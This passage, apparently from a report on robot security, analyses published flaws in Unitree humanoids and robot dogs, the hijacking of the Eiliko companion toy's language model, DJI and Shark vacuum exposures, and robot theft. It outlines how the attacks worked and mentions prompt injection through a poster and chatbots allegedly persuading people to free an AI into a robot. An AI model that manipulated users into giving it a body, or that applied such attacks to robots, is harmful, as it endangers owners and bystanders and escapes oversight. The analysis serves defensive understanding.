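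Recovery also differs because a robot's memory of the conversation, unlike a person's, can be cleared. Clearing it removes an injected instruction, though it would not remove a planted trigger.

The most useful difference may be that a robot's planner does not need final control over the robot's movements. A controller can limit the robot's speed near people whatever the planner requests, and text on a poster cannot change that limit because the controller does not process text. This protection works only if the planner cannot turn it off. According to Antipov, BT6 found a command in the Go2's firmware that disables obstacle avoidance.

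## Unitree's G1 humanoid: published flaws and the maker's responses

A speed limit in a robot's controller protects people only if strangers can't rewrite the controller. Between September 2025 and August 2026, researchers twice showed that someone near a Unitree G1 could take full control of it without the owner's password. Unitree responded very differently to the two reports.

Unitree had faced such reports before. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) describes an apparent backdoor in an older robot dog, the Go1, that let outsiders watch Unitree's customers. In a reply printed in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company called it a vulnerability and blamed hackers who had illegally obtained a management key.

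### UniPwn: one secret shared by every robot

On September 20, 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a set of flaws in how Unitree's robots join Wi-Fi networks. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) says that, to the magazine's knowledge, this was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

A new robot has to accept Bluetooth messages from an unfamiliar phone, because the phone supplies the network details. Unitree encrypted these messages with the same secret key in every robot, so anyone who learned the key from one robot could pass as the owner of another. The robots also did not check the contents of the messages properly, which let an outsider gain root access.

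UniPwn affected the G1, the larger H1 humanoid, and the Go2 and B2 robot dogs. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) also lists the R1, though the evidence for that model is thinner. *CVE-2025-35027* (AHA!, 2025), the catalogue entry for one of the flaws, gives tested firmware versions only for the Go2 and G1 and doesn't mention the R1.

The published demonstration only restarted the robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could also install hidden software that sent out data and blocked later updates. He says he tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, but they ignored him.

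Unitree was hard to reach as well. The researchers first contacted it on May 14. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* (2025) lists LinkedIn, GitHub and many email addresses among the channels they tried. According to AHA!, Unitree indicated on July 20 that a fix might take years. Unitree stopped replying that month, and Makris posted the shared keys on X.

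Publishing the flaws before there was a fix put owners at risk, and most of them had probably never heard of the problem. But the researchers had already spent four months trying to get the flaws fixed, and the robots would have been just as vulnerable to anyone else who found them. Publication drew a response from Unitree, which said on September 29 that it had "immediately" begun work on the problems, had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon. "Immediately" is hard to reconcile with a first report in May. On October 7, AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not fixed the flaw in its entry.

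In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to switch off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network. He added that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which few households could do.

### What Alias Robotics praised and criticised

Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, produced two papers on the G1 that September. For the first, Mayoral-Vilches took the robot apart, copied its files, watched its network traffic, studied its encryption and ran an AI agent on it. The second, written with Makris and Finisterre, is a shorter summary that adds UniPwn. The three reported their findings to Unitree before they published.

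Both papers are more complimentary about the G1 than the headlines about them. They praise the two layers of encryption around the robot's configuration files and the master program that manages its other programs, of which there are 26 by the second paper's count. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot.

The researchers say Unitree's encryption is well designed but badly implemented. The outer layer uses the same fixed key for every G1, and the key is stored in the robot's software, so they could remove that layer completely. They worked out only part of the inner layer. Reading a configuration file makes other flaws easier to find, but it doesn't give anyone control of a robot.

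The praise needs some caution because the second paper contradicts itself. Its table comparing the G1 with the industry average lists the robot as having no secrets built into its software, but the paper describes two, the encryption key and the Bluetooth key behind UniPwn. The table also gives no source for the industry average. It's fair to conclude that Unitree had put more thought into security than the researchers expected, but the comparison doesn't show how far ahead of other makers it was.

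### Telemetry every five minutes

The G1 also sent telemetry to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying the person operating it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded ten minutes of this on September 9, 2025. Each message was about 4.5 kilobytes long and contained:

- the battery's charge, voltages and temperatures
- the robot's orientation, and the force and temperature at every joint
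- which programs for movement, speech, perception and updates were switched on
- how hard the computer was working and how much memory and storage it was using

They argue that sending this without consent or notice breaks European data protection law.

The more alarming claim, made in the first paper's abstract, is that the G1 transmits audio and visual data. The robot continuously captures sound and contains software for streaming video to the cloud, but the researchers write in the second paper that they could not confirm from their limited inspection that either was used for surveillance.

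In the second paper, the researchers report traffic of about one megabit per second on the main telemetry connection, which would come to some 77 megabytes in ten minutes. But the messages they describe would add up to less than 15 kilobytes. Either the higher figure was a brief peak or a mistake, or the robot was sending a great deal of data that the researchers did not capture. A longer recording by someone else could settle this fairly easily.

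Unitree disputes the accusation in its September statement, which is summarised most fully in Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). The company says its robots are offline by default and customers have to set up and authorise any connection. A connected robot may send basic information, such as its serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country. Unitree says it collects no private or sensitive data without authorisation.

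"Health status" is a reasonable description of the messages the researchers captured. But permission to join a Wi-Fi network is different from permission to send a report every five minutes, and an owner who connects a robot to use its app may not realise they have agreed to both. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026), which summarises a Tech Times report, mentions no independent audit that has settled the dispute. By then the US Federal Communications Commission had put Unitree on its list of companies it considers national security risks, though the listing is not technical evidence about what a G1 transmits.

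### Two more findings over the winter

In December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao told a conference of the CCC, a German hackers' association, about the attack on the robots' AI agent and also about a flaw in Unitree's cloud management. The flaw let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. It was potentially worse than UniPwn because the attacker did not have to be nearby.

In February 2026, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, published a catalogue entry on Unitree's firmware updates. According to *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), outsiders could undo the encryption on these updates, so someone could alter an update and a robot would still accept it. The flaw appeared to affect every model Unitree was selling at the time.

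Encryption of this kind mainly keeps people from reading an update, whereas signed firmware would let the robot refuse an altered one. If outsiders can produce an altered update that the robot accepts, the owner is the last safeguard. According to the full entry, reproduced in Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-1442*, there was no publicly documented way to install altered firmware without the owner's knowledge. That is reassuring about covert tampering, but much less so about someone persuading the owner that an altered file is genuine.

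Exploit Intel also lists a score of 0.0001, a forecast of a one in 10,000 chance that anyone will exploit the flaw within a month. Such forecasts rely largely on attacks that security companies detect on networks, so they probably don't account for an owner being talked into altering a robot at home.

### UniBLEed: a key for anyone with an account

Olivier Laflamme spent about three months examining the G1 and published UniBLEed on August 27, 2026. It covers two flaws, either of which gives an attacker root access to the computer that controls the robot's movement. CVE-2026-76640 is a Bluetooth flaw, and exploiting CVE-2026-76639 requires a connection to the robot's local network.

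The Bluetooth attack depended on two mistakes. First, the robot accepted the initial setup messages from any nearby device without Bluetooth pairing, the step in which two devices agree to trust each other. Second, the attacker then needed that robot's secret key, which Unitree's cloud service gave to anyone logged in to a Unitree account without checking whether they owned the robot. Laflamme then used other software errors to gain full control.

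Account binding should have prevented this, but it offers little protection if the company's servers don't check who owns the robot before sending a key.

Both official entries, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) and *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), cover the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists separately from the standard G1, running firmware 1.5.2 or earlier. Paganini (2026) goes further than the entries in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, writing that the attack worked on any G1 within Bluetooth range. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that nobody has confirmed whether other Unitree robots have the same flaws.

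Laflamme says an intruder could, among other things, spy through a G1's camera and microphones, make it say obscene things in public, replace its AI models and switch off its collision detection. He says the robot weighs about 90 pounds and could seriously hurt a child it ran into. A software flaw could also let someone steal the robot, and Laflamme says he would be annoyed if somebody walked it off his campus.

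### Could an infection spread from robot to robot?

The UniPwn and UniBLEed disclosures both call their attacks "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could take over others within Bluetooth range, and those could then do the same. The reasoning is sound, since a G1 has its own Bluetooth radio and computer, but Laflamme tested this spread on only two robots in one room.

Two robots are enough to show that the attack can pass from one to another, but too few to show much about how far it would spread. Unitree delivered more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, but most owners presumably have no other G1 within UniPwn's range, which Humanoid Guide puts at about 30 metres. An outbreak is much more plausible in a laboratory or rental company with a dozen machines in one room than on a street of private houses.

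UniBLEed also needed a fresh key for each new robot. The keys came from Unitree's servers, so the company could stop the published version from spreading by changing its own service. It could not have stopped UniPwn that way, because every robot already contained the same key.

### Who has checked the fixes

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published. Laflamme says this breaks his exact method. According to The Hacker News, as of late August the method required either an account tied to the target robot or a key the attacker already had. Someone who had collected keys before July might still have been able to use them.

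The cloud change did not fix the flaw that an attacker could reach over the local network. Owners needed new firmware to fix it, and on August 28 The Hacker News could not find any Unitree guidance that named a fixed version.

Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on September 1. Laflamme says it reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, but he has not tested it, and no one else appears to have published a test. It is less clear whether the update also fixes the network flaw. Installing the update is clearly worthwhile, but the evidence so far that it works comes indirectly from Unitree.

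It is less clear whether UniPwn has been fixed. Humanoid Guide wrote in September 2026 that independent researchers had not documented a public patch, and that the design behind the exploit was still in production firmware. Laflamme's work suggests that this is at least partly out of date, because he went to considerable trouble to obtain a separate key for each robot. He would probably not have needed to if the old shared key still worked on his G1 EDU.

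He also found that the software that handles Wi-Fi details still didn't properly check its input, the same sort of error Makris and Finisterre had reported a year earlier. Unitree seems to have replaced the access protection without fixing much of the software it protected.

### How Unitree's handling changed

Laflamme calls his work with Unitree close to ideal. The company fixed its cloud service within about two months of his report and paid him on August 6. Paganini quotes Laflamme's timeline, which lists $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the other attack. In December, Modern Robotics & A.I. put his bounties at $6,700 without breaking down the total, so the extra $1,700 may be a later payment.

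This is an improvement on 2025, when the researchers got months of inconclusive exchanges and then silence. Paying for reports gives researchers a reason to go to the company first. It also suggests that someone at Unitree now has the authority to reply, verify a flaw and spend money on it.

But the comparison makes Unitree look a little better than it should, because a missing check on a company's own server is far easier to fix than software on thousands of robots. Firmware is a fairer comparison, and by that measure Unitree responded faster in 2026 than in 2025, though not as fast as the praise implies. In 2025, UniPwn remained unfixed almost five months after the first report. In 2026, Unitree released new firmware between three and four months after Laflamme found the cloud flaw, and five days after he published the details.

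Unitree has also not improved at informing its customers. In 2025 it neglected the researchers but eventually issued a public statement. In 2026 it worked well with the researcher, but it appears to have made no public statement about UniBLEed. The Hacker News asked the company which versions were fixed and which robots were affected, and had received no answer by the time its article was published. Owners learned most of what they know from Laflamme and the press. A short notice listing the affected models and the safe version would have taken Unitree very little effort.

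### What a misled owner or visitor could have changed

An attacker close enough to a vulnerable G1 could carry out either Bluetooth attack without anyone's help, and so did not need to win the owner's trust first. AHA!'s severity rating for UniPwn states that no user action is necessary, and VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* states the same for UniBLEed.

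The Bluetooth attack still required proximity, so a chatbot on a distant server would need a person or device within range of the robot to send the message. The cloud flaw reported in December 2025 had no such requirement, so of these flaws it depended least on human involvement. None of these reports describes anyone using the flaws against an owner.

Before the fixes, a visitor could do nearly as much to a G1 as its owner could. A guest whom a chatbot had convinced that a conscious being was trapped in the robot would not have needed the owner's password or time alone with it. They would still have needed considerable technical skill or a great deal of help, because UniBLEed was difficult work. In Anthropic's robot dog tests, the models used ordinary programming access, so the results don't show that a model could have guided a beginner through UniBLEed.

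Since the July fix, a stranger's account can no longer obtain the key. The owner's account still can, so an attacker can instead talk an owner with older firmware into using the key or sharing it. The ownership check cannot detect this because it verifies only whose account is making the request, not why. The altered updates described in February also depend on the owner being willing to install one.

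An owner can also do harm by refusing a security update, which would leave the robot with every flaw the update was meant to fix. Someone who believes the maker is holding a chatbot captive may well refuse an update because they see it as an attempt to silence the chatbot.

Persuasion was therefore an inefficient way to attack a G1 for most of this period. It becomes relatively more attractive as Unitree fixes the technical flaws. Even with updated firmware, an owner who is talked into connecting a language model through the normal programming access can give the model control of the robot's movements.

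### What Unitree could have seen

The UniPwn attack took place entirely between the attacker's device and the robot, without involving Unitree's servers. The company could first have noticed it in the robot's telemetry, where a disabled perception program or an unusually busy computer might have looked odd.

It would have been weak evidence, because developers do both things for ordinary reasons. Developers, universities and research institutes bought 74% of the humanoids Unitree sold in 2025, according to Humanoid Guide. An intruder with root access can also stop or change the reports, and a robot that has stopped reporting looks much like one that is switched off.

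UniBLEed left Unitree with better evidence, because every key came from its own cloud service, which could have recorded which account requested each robot's key. A request from an account with no connection to the robot should have been suspicious, especially if that account had made several. After adding the ownership check, Unitree could have applied it to any old requests it had on record and warned the affected owners. The published reports don't mention whether it did.

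A persuaded owner would have left no such trace, because the request would have come from the right account, probably from the usual phone, for a robot the person owned. The G1's chat program has a separate connection that could carry transcripts of what people say to the robot. But James planned his chatbot's escape in ChatGPT, and an owner in his position would probably do the same, so the conversation that explained the request would be on another company's servers.

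## Home robots: exposed fleets and owners who replace the firmware

A companion robot and its conversations usually run through the same company's servers. This could help the company notice a problem, but it also gives an intruder on those servers access to both. In October 2026, The Verge reported that security researcher Sammy Azdoufal had gained this kind of access to Eiliko, a talking toy robot made by Energize Lab.

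### What Energize Lab exposed

TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises the investigation, in which Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko, an average of about 190 per robot. More than 31,000 of the user profiles belonged to children. Bliźniuk's *Ta zabawka może szpiegować wasze dzieci. Słodki robot nie dba o prywatność* (2026) describes the robot as a digital companion meant to talk with children.

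The service had also used the conversations to write a profile of each user, with their name, age, birthday, occupation, relationships and personality, and stored it alongside email and IP addresses. One profile described a 52-year-old customer service worker who "has difficulty trusting family members" and "currently feels isolated". A romance scammer would normally have to chat with someone for a long time to learn that. Azdoufal searched the database for "suicide" and found passages in which users had asked about death. Photographs of children and short audio recordings were at web addresses that anyone could open.

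The Verge also tested the access on a new customer, one of its own reporters, who bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. Within minutes, Azdoufal had the whole transcript. The reporter had asked the toy whether it shared what it heard, and its answer, "Your secrets are safe with me," was in the transcript.

Azdoufal then changed the toy's memory and the way its language model responded. The toy called the reporter Martha, invented a car crash that had killed both the reporter's parents, and argued that the Earth was flat. When the reporter mentioned a teacher who disagreed, it replied that the teacher was wrong and that it had checked for itself. In a later test, it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands.

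TechSpot counts two other replies as safeguards that still worked. The toy warned against getting into a stranger's car, and when asked whether vaccines cause autism, it said it was still learning about the topic. The second reply is a weak safeguard because it does not correct the false claim.

Azdoufal says an attacker could have made such changes to the whole fleet at once. This is plausible because the robots depended on the same service, but the published tests changed only one robot, whose user knew about the experiment.

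Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposed conversations, according to TechSpot. It is unclear which flaws the company has fixed, so owners have little reason to assume their conversations are now private.

Qué!'s *El robot Eiliko guarda tus secretos en servidores chinos* (2026) puts the Chinese servers in its headline. Their location may matter to someone worried about the Chinese government, but it made little difference to an outsider like Azdoufal. In his earlier case, which involved robot vacuums from the Chinese company DJI, he was in Spain and the data, according to DJI, was on servers in the United States.

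### A stranger behind a familiar voice

Researchers had found ways to speak through home robots before. Which?'s *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed* describes a small home robot that an attacker could have driven around, watched through and used to talk to the family. Kaspersky's *Vulnerabilities in a toy robot permitting snooping. Seriously* describes flaws that would have let attackers call the robots. The makers fixed both products. In both cases, the household would have heard a stranger, which should alarm most adults.

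Eiliko is more worrying because the altered words came from the character the household already knew. Whoever controlled it could also have read what the user had told it for months, and so learned whom they trusted and what they feared. The toy is unlikely to hurt anyone by itself, but it might get a person to do something harmful.

Some of these users may be easy to influence. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that rates media for children, warns that AI toys create emotional attachment by design and advises against them for children aged five and under. In its poll, 22% of parents wanted an AI toy to be a companion, and 56% said they did not. The group is mainly concerned that children will become dependent on the toys, so its warning doesn't show that children would obey them. In the romance-baiting experiment, people complied with a language model's request more often than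 with a human's, but they thought they were typing to a person. There seems to be no comparable experiment with a robot that someone has lived with.

There also appears to be no published case of anyone using a hijacked companion robot to persuade a household to do something. The closest is a cruder case of harassment, which the robots' owners noticed at once. In 2024, strangers took over several Ecovacs robot vacuums in American homes and shouted racist abuse through their speakers, as the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that October.

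Other toy makers have leaked conversations, though outsiders are not known to have been able to change what those toys said. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that anyone with a Gmail account could read children's chats with Bondu's stuffed animals on a web page. Bondu quickly closed the page and said it had found no misuse beyond the researchers' own visits. According to *AI Toy Maker Exposes Children's Conversations in Data Breach* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, US senators revealed that the toy maker Miko had left thousands of its toys' audio replies in an open database. Someone who can only read such records could still phone or email a family and sound as if they knew them.

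The lack of cases is weaker evidence against tampering for a talking robot than for a vacuum. Language models make false and odd statements without any interference, so a parent who heard Eiliko claim that the Earth is flat would probably blame the AI. A careful manipulator would also avoid claims that strange, which would make the tampering even harder to notice.

In December 2026, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reported that Amazon was also introducing strict safety checks for AI toys sold for children. These checks will catch a flaw like Eiliko's only if they cover the maker's servers, because a toy can pass a test of its behavior while its database is open to outsiders.

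### The vacuums that answered to the wrong owner

Azdoufal had found the DJI flaw eight months earlier, when he wanted to steer his new Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and to write his own app. The servers should have limited his login to his own vacuum, but they gave him an owner's access to thousands of them.

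Reports give different numbers of exposed devices because they count different things. In *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, Hollister (2026) describes a live demonstration he watched for The Verge. Within nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected over 100,000 of their messages. Hollister rounds the number of vacuums to about 7,000. The total is over 10,000 if it includes DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers.

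Azdoufal could steer the vacuums, see through their cameras, switch on their microphones and view floor plans of the homes. Semafor's *Robot vacuum hack exposes live video from 7,000 customers* (2026) describes what he could have accessed, but he is known to have watched much less.

Claude Code helped Azdoufal reach DJI's servers through an app the company had not written, but the missing check was DJI's mistake. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* warns that such tools make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to exploit flaws. This is probably true in general, but Azdoufal's case is weak evidence for it because he is head of AI at a property management company and already knew a good deal about software. It is better evidence that an owner using a coding agent can accidentally gain control of other people's robots.

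DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it discovered the flaw internally in late January, and that two researchers then reported it through the company's bug bounty programme. It installed fixes on February 8 and 10 without owners having to do anything. DJI attributes the unusual activity mainly to researchers' tests and says it found no evidence that anyone misused customer data. It presumably relied on its own logs, which outsiders can't check.

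DJI says the matter is resolved, but this applies only to the flaw it describes. According to TechSpot's report on the vacuums, Azdoufal found other weaknesses, including one so serious that The Verge withheld the details. Still, DJI explained what had happened and gave dates for its fixes, while Energize Lab seems to have told its customers much less.

The flaw in the Romo vacuum gave an intruder a moving camera, which is probably the better tool for spying on a house. The flaws in the Eiliko toy gave access to a character that could hold a conversation, which is probably more useful for social engineering because people confide in the toy and expect it to answer.

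### Why owners alter their robots

Some owners respond to risks like these by disconnecting their robots from the maker's cloud. Valetudo, free software maintained by Sören Beye, runs on several brands of robot vacuum and replaces that cloud. The owner controls the vacuum over the home network, without an account, and the floor plan stays in the house.

Valetudo lets owners use a robot vacuum without going through the maker's servers. It is often called replacement firmware, although the maker's own programs still steer the vacuum and run its motors. Installing it requires root access, which makers don't normally give customers. The resulting firmware is jailbroken in the sense that the owner has removed the maker's requirement to use its servers.

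The Romo case is a good argument for replacing the firmware. Azdoufal reached the vacuums through DJI's servers, so he could not have reached one that never contacted them. But the owner then becomes responsible for security, and a badly protected home network could still let someone in.

Owners also want their machines to outlast the company that made them. Embodied, the American maker of an $800 children's companion robot called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing and that the robots would stop working without its servers. Some children were attached to theirs. A project called OpenMoxie then let families run a server at home, with Embodied's help. A parent who sets up a computer to keep a talking robot running has a sensible reason, but the behavior looks much like what James did in his basement.

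Price is a third motive. Unitree sells its Go2 robot dog in several versions and officially reserves full programming access for the EDU, which costs several times as much as the cheapest one. Enthusiasts have found ways to unlock programming access on the cheaper versions, which have largely the same body. This can give students and hobbyists who can't afford the EDU a robot they can program.

### What makers object to, and what owners lose

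Makers have a commercial reason to object when customers unlock features they didn't pay for, and they also have a safety argument. When security researchers criticised the way DJI's drone apps updated themselves, DJI said in a statement that this function helped stop people from using hacked apps to get around its limits on where and how high a drone may fly.

That argument is strong for drones, because the limits mostly protect other people, such as plane passengers, but weak for a vacuum cleaner, whose owner bears most of the risk. A robot dog falls in between. A humanoid that weighs as much as a child is closer to the drone, since visitors and neighbours' children may be within its reach.

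Restricting a feature to more expensive versions of the Go2 can also make the cheaper ones safer. Unitree lists a top speed of 2.5 metres per second for the cheapest version and 3.5 for the next one up, and the dog weighs about 15 kilograms. If software accounts for the difference, removing the limit would nearly double the energy of a collision at top speed, from about 47 joules to 92. That is not necessarily reckless, because Unitree sells a dog that goes that fast, but the owner of the cheaper dog may not realise how much the energy would increase. More worryingly, BT6 found a command that disables obstacle avoidance in the Go2, and root access could let an owner use such a command.

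Owners who alter their robots often lose the warranty and access to the maker's app, and a failed attempt can leave the machine unusable. Automatic updates may also stop. Losing updates would not have mattered for the Romo flaw, which DJI fixed without any action from owners, but Unitree's customers needed new firmware to fix at least one of the UniBLEed flaws.

Updates can also conflict with root access. Makers don't usually offer root access, so owners often rely on a security flaw to get it. When the maker fixes the flaw, it locks out those owners along with intruders. An owner who refuses the update to keep root access may leave the robot open to intruders too. The fairest solution would be for makers to offer official root access, so that owners wouldn't have to choose between access and security fixes.

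### The same act for different reasons

An owner deceived by a chatbot may do the same things as a hobbyist, who buys an ordinary robot, looks up instructions and gains root access, possibly with a language model's help at every step. Azdoufal did much of this to steer his vacuum with a game controller. He could have sent DJI's servers the same requests if a chatbot had convinced him that a conscious being was trapped inside the vacuum.

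Manipulation and honest advice can also rely on the same reasons. Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that federal agents were watching him, which was part of a delusion. But a chatbot's warning to an Eiliko owner that outsiders can read their conversations may be true, and the G1 did send out telemetry without notice. A model trying to get an owner to cut off the maker would therefore not need to invent a reason, although it could still hide its purpose. A model that recommends Valetudo because the owner asked for privacy, and describes the drawbacks honestly, is giving ordinary advice.

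One could instead check whether the robot loses or gains an outside connection afterwards. Valetudo removes one, while someone trying to give a chatbot a body adds one. This difference is useful for vacuums but not for robots that people buy to experiment with AI, because plenty of hobbyists would like to give a robot dog orders in plain language, as one of Anthropic's teams did.

If makers locked every robot completely to stop misled owners, they would punish the much larger group who alter their own machines as an ordinary hobby. There are no published cases of chatbots talking people into altering their robots. Locking robots would also make them less secure in the long run, because it would be harder for outsiders to find flaws. Azdoufal found the Romo flaw by going around the official app, and Mayoral-Vilches had to take a G1 apart to learn what it was sending.

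Locking only part of the robot's software would restrict hobbyists less. A maker could let owners replace the cloud connection and write their own programs, while keeping the limits on speed and force in a separate controller that accepts only signed firmware. A misled owner could still give a chatbot access to the robot's camera and microphone, but could not remove those limits by changing the software.

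## Robot theft and what a stolen machine gives away

Azdoufal learned how DJI's servers worked by experimenting with his own vacuum. A thief could do the same with a stolen robot, and would also get any data its owner had left on it.

### Thefts on record

Most of the thefts that police or news outlets have described involve delivery and restaurant robots, which work among strangers. On the night of April 25, 2019, a man in Berkeley, California, put a Kiwibot, a food-delivery robot worth $2,500, in the trunk of his car. The company reported the theft at 11:30 p.m., and police followed the robot's GPS signal to an apartment complex, where they made it move by remote control and heard it in the trunk of a parked car. The man told officers he was sick of the robots roaming the city's streets, according to Berkeleyside's *Police* (2019).

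In 2023, two men tried to steal a Serve Robotics delivery robot in Los Angeles but failed. The robot filmed them, and a court convicted both, according to Engadget's *A food delivery robot's footage led to a criminal conviction in LA*. Serve gave the police some of the video without being asked and some after a subpoena. The police department later said it gets such footage only when the robot company is the victim of a crime, according to Audacy's *LAPD addresses use of delivery robot footage claims*.

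heise online's *Attempted theft* describes a man in San José, California, who grabbed a restaurant's 60-kilogram serving robot after staff had let him in to use the toilet. Two employees got it back and he escaped, so nobody knows what he wanted it for. Zheng, in *China's new robocop*, reports a more ordinary theft in Nanjing. On the day his lease ended, a man left a shared flat with more than 9,000 yuan (about $1,300) of his flatmate's belongings, including a robot that later helped police find him.

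None of these reports mentions a language model. A chatbot allegedly sent Gavalas to intercept a truck in Miami and take a robot, but there was no robot. His appears to be the only published case of this kind.

Police reports of stolen humanoids or robot dogs are hard to find, perhaps partly because a theft from a laboratory or rental company can be recorded simply as missing equipment. A humanoid's weight is not much of an obstacle to theft. NEO weighs about half as much as the restaurant robot, and a thief with the right access could make a humanoid walk out by itself.

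The published cases are a poor guide to how often stolen robots are recovered, because a robot that helps catch its own thief makes a good news story, while one that disappears for good may never be reported. Kiwi also noticed its loss the same evening, whereas a family on holiday might not notice for a week.

### What only a thief can get

Some of what a robot stores is specific to its owner, such as a map of the home, the Wi-Fi password and perhaps recordings. Anyone who wants to get that information from the machine itself needs that particular robot, so they have a reason to steal it or talk the owner into handing it over.

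The rest is the same, or at least works the same way, in every robot of that model. The Bluetooth key behind UniPwn was identical in every affected Unitree robot, so any customer could have extracted it from their own machine. An attacker who wants this kind of secret can buy a robot, which is safer than stealing one and easier than persuading a stranger.

### One Shark vacuum and many others

In July 2026, a researcher who uses the name tokay0 published details of a flaw in robot vacuums made by SharkNinja, an American company. Each vacuum contains a digital certificate that proves its identity to cloud servers SharkNinja rents from Amazon. Tokay0 opened a vacuum, extracted its certificate, and found that it also let him send commands to other Shark vacuums connected to the same regional group of Amazon data centres.

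Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the system to a set of private inboxes, one for each vacuum. The certificate should have opened only one inbox, but SharkNinja's rules were too broad. The vacuums also used root access to run commands sent this way, so the commands could do much more than start the cleaning.

In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), Edwin Shuttleworth, who tests products for the security firm Finite State, explains that the servers correctly checked which vacuum was connecting but did not properly check what it was allowed to do. DJI had made a similar mistake with Azdoufal's login, according to IAPP's *Thought for the week*, though he didn't have to open his vacuum.

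Tokay0 tested the attack on two vacuums he had bought, each a different model. He used the certificate from one to take control of the other and watch live video from its camera. On models with the necessary hardware, an attacker could also have copied the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password, which the vacuum stored unencrypted.

He also watched the traffic in one region for 24 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that he counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers, and that 673,816 of those devices (44%) sent a reply linked to the command feature.

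The second figure counts vacuums that replied, which suggests they had the feature the attack relied on but does not show that anyone hacked them. Tokay0 took control only of his own machine. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

Reports differ slightly on how he got the replies. Tom's Hardware writes that the devices answered "a command probe", which suggests he sent them something, while Vacuum Wars describes him as only observing them. If he did send a probe, he did a little more than watch strangers' devices, but getting a reply would not mean he had controlled them.

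The figure could be too low as an estimate of how many vacuums were at risk, because it covers one region on one day and leaves out vacuums elsewhere and any that were switched off. It could also be too high, because a reply is only indirect evidence that the attack would have worked on that device. Tokay0 wrote that the number of affected devices was difficult to estimate. He found it even harder to tell which devices had certificates with the excessive permissions, though an attacker needed only one of those.

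He had reported the flaw on March 1. SharkNinja fixed it on July 20, a week after he published, by changing its cloud service, so owners had nothing to install. The evidence for the fix is fairly good because tokay0 also lists the flaw as patched, as Modern Robotics & A.I. notes.

The fix stops one vacuum from commanding another, but it did not require changing the vacuums, so a thief can presumably still read the owner's Wi-Fi password from an affected model. Owners should change that password if their vacuum goes missing, and preferably also when they sell it.

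### AI models that travel with the robot

If an AI model runs on the robot's own computer, its weights are stored there, and they may be the most valuable thing a thief could copy.

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device in June 2025 as a vision-language-action model that works without a data network. A second version followed in July 2026. Google DeepMind says on its product page, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, that the model can adapt to a completely new robot with fewer than 200 examples. This helps customers, but it would also help a thief run a stolen copy on a different machine.

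*Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a Google DeepMind model card, reports that the new version's success rate on a robot made by Dexmate rose from 24.4% to 75.6% as it received more hours of training data per task. The old version reached only 33.3%.

Helix, the model that the American company Figure developed for its humanoids, also runs entirely on the robot's own processors, according to New Equipment Digest's *Helix*. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a newer version that spent four minutes emptying and reloading a dishwasher "entirely from onboard sensors". The newer version probably still runs on the robot, although the quoted phrase covers only the sensors. Figure replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written movement code with a neural network trained on over 1,000 hours of human motion, so someone who copied all the weights would also get much of the robot's ability to walk and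 balance.

Google's model would disappoint someone like James, who wanted to rescue a chatbot. It outputs only numbers that specify a robot's movements and cannot hold a conversation. Google tested it mainly on stationary robots with two arms, and lists robots with many joints among the model's weaknesses. A stolen copy would also come without the safety layers Google recommends, such as a second model that judges whether a task is safe and a controller that prevents collisions.

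Many of the AI models that control robots are not worth stealing because anyone can download them. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, published the weights of its model π0 in February 2025, and Nvidia published those of GR00T N1, a model for humanoids, the following month. Google built Gemini Robotics On-Device on Gemma, a family of general-purpose models whose weights it publishes, but gives the robot version only to selected testers.

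### How makers can protect the weights

A maker can encrypt the robot's storage so that a thief who removes the memory chip cannot read it without the key. The key needs to be kept off that chip, ideally in a part of the processor that other software can't read. The robot also needs secure start-up, which checks the software's signature every time the robot starts. Otherwise, a thief could start the robot with different software and use that to unlock the storage.

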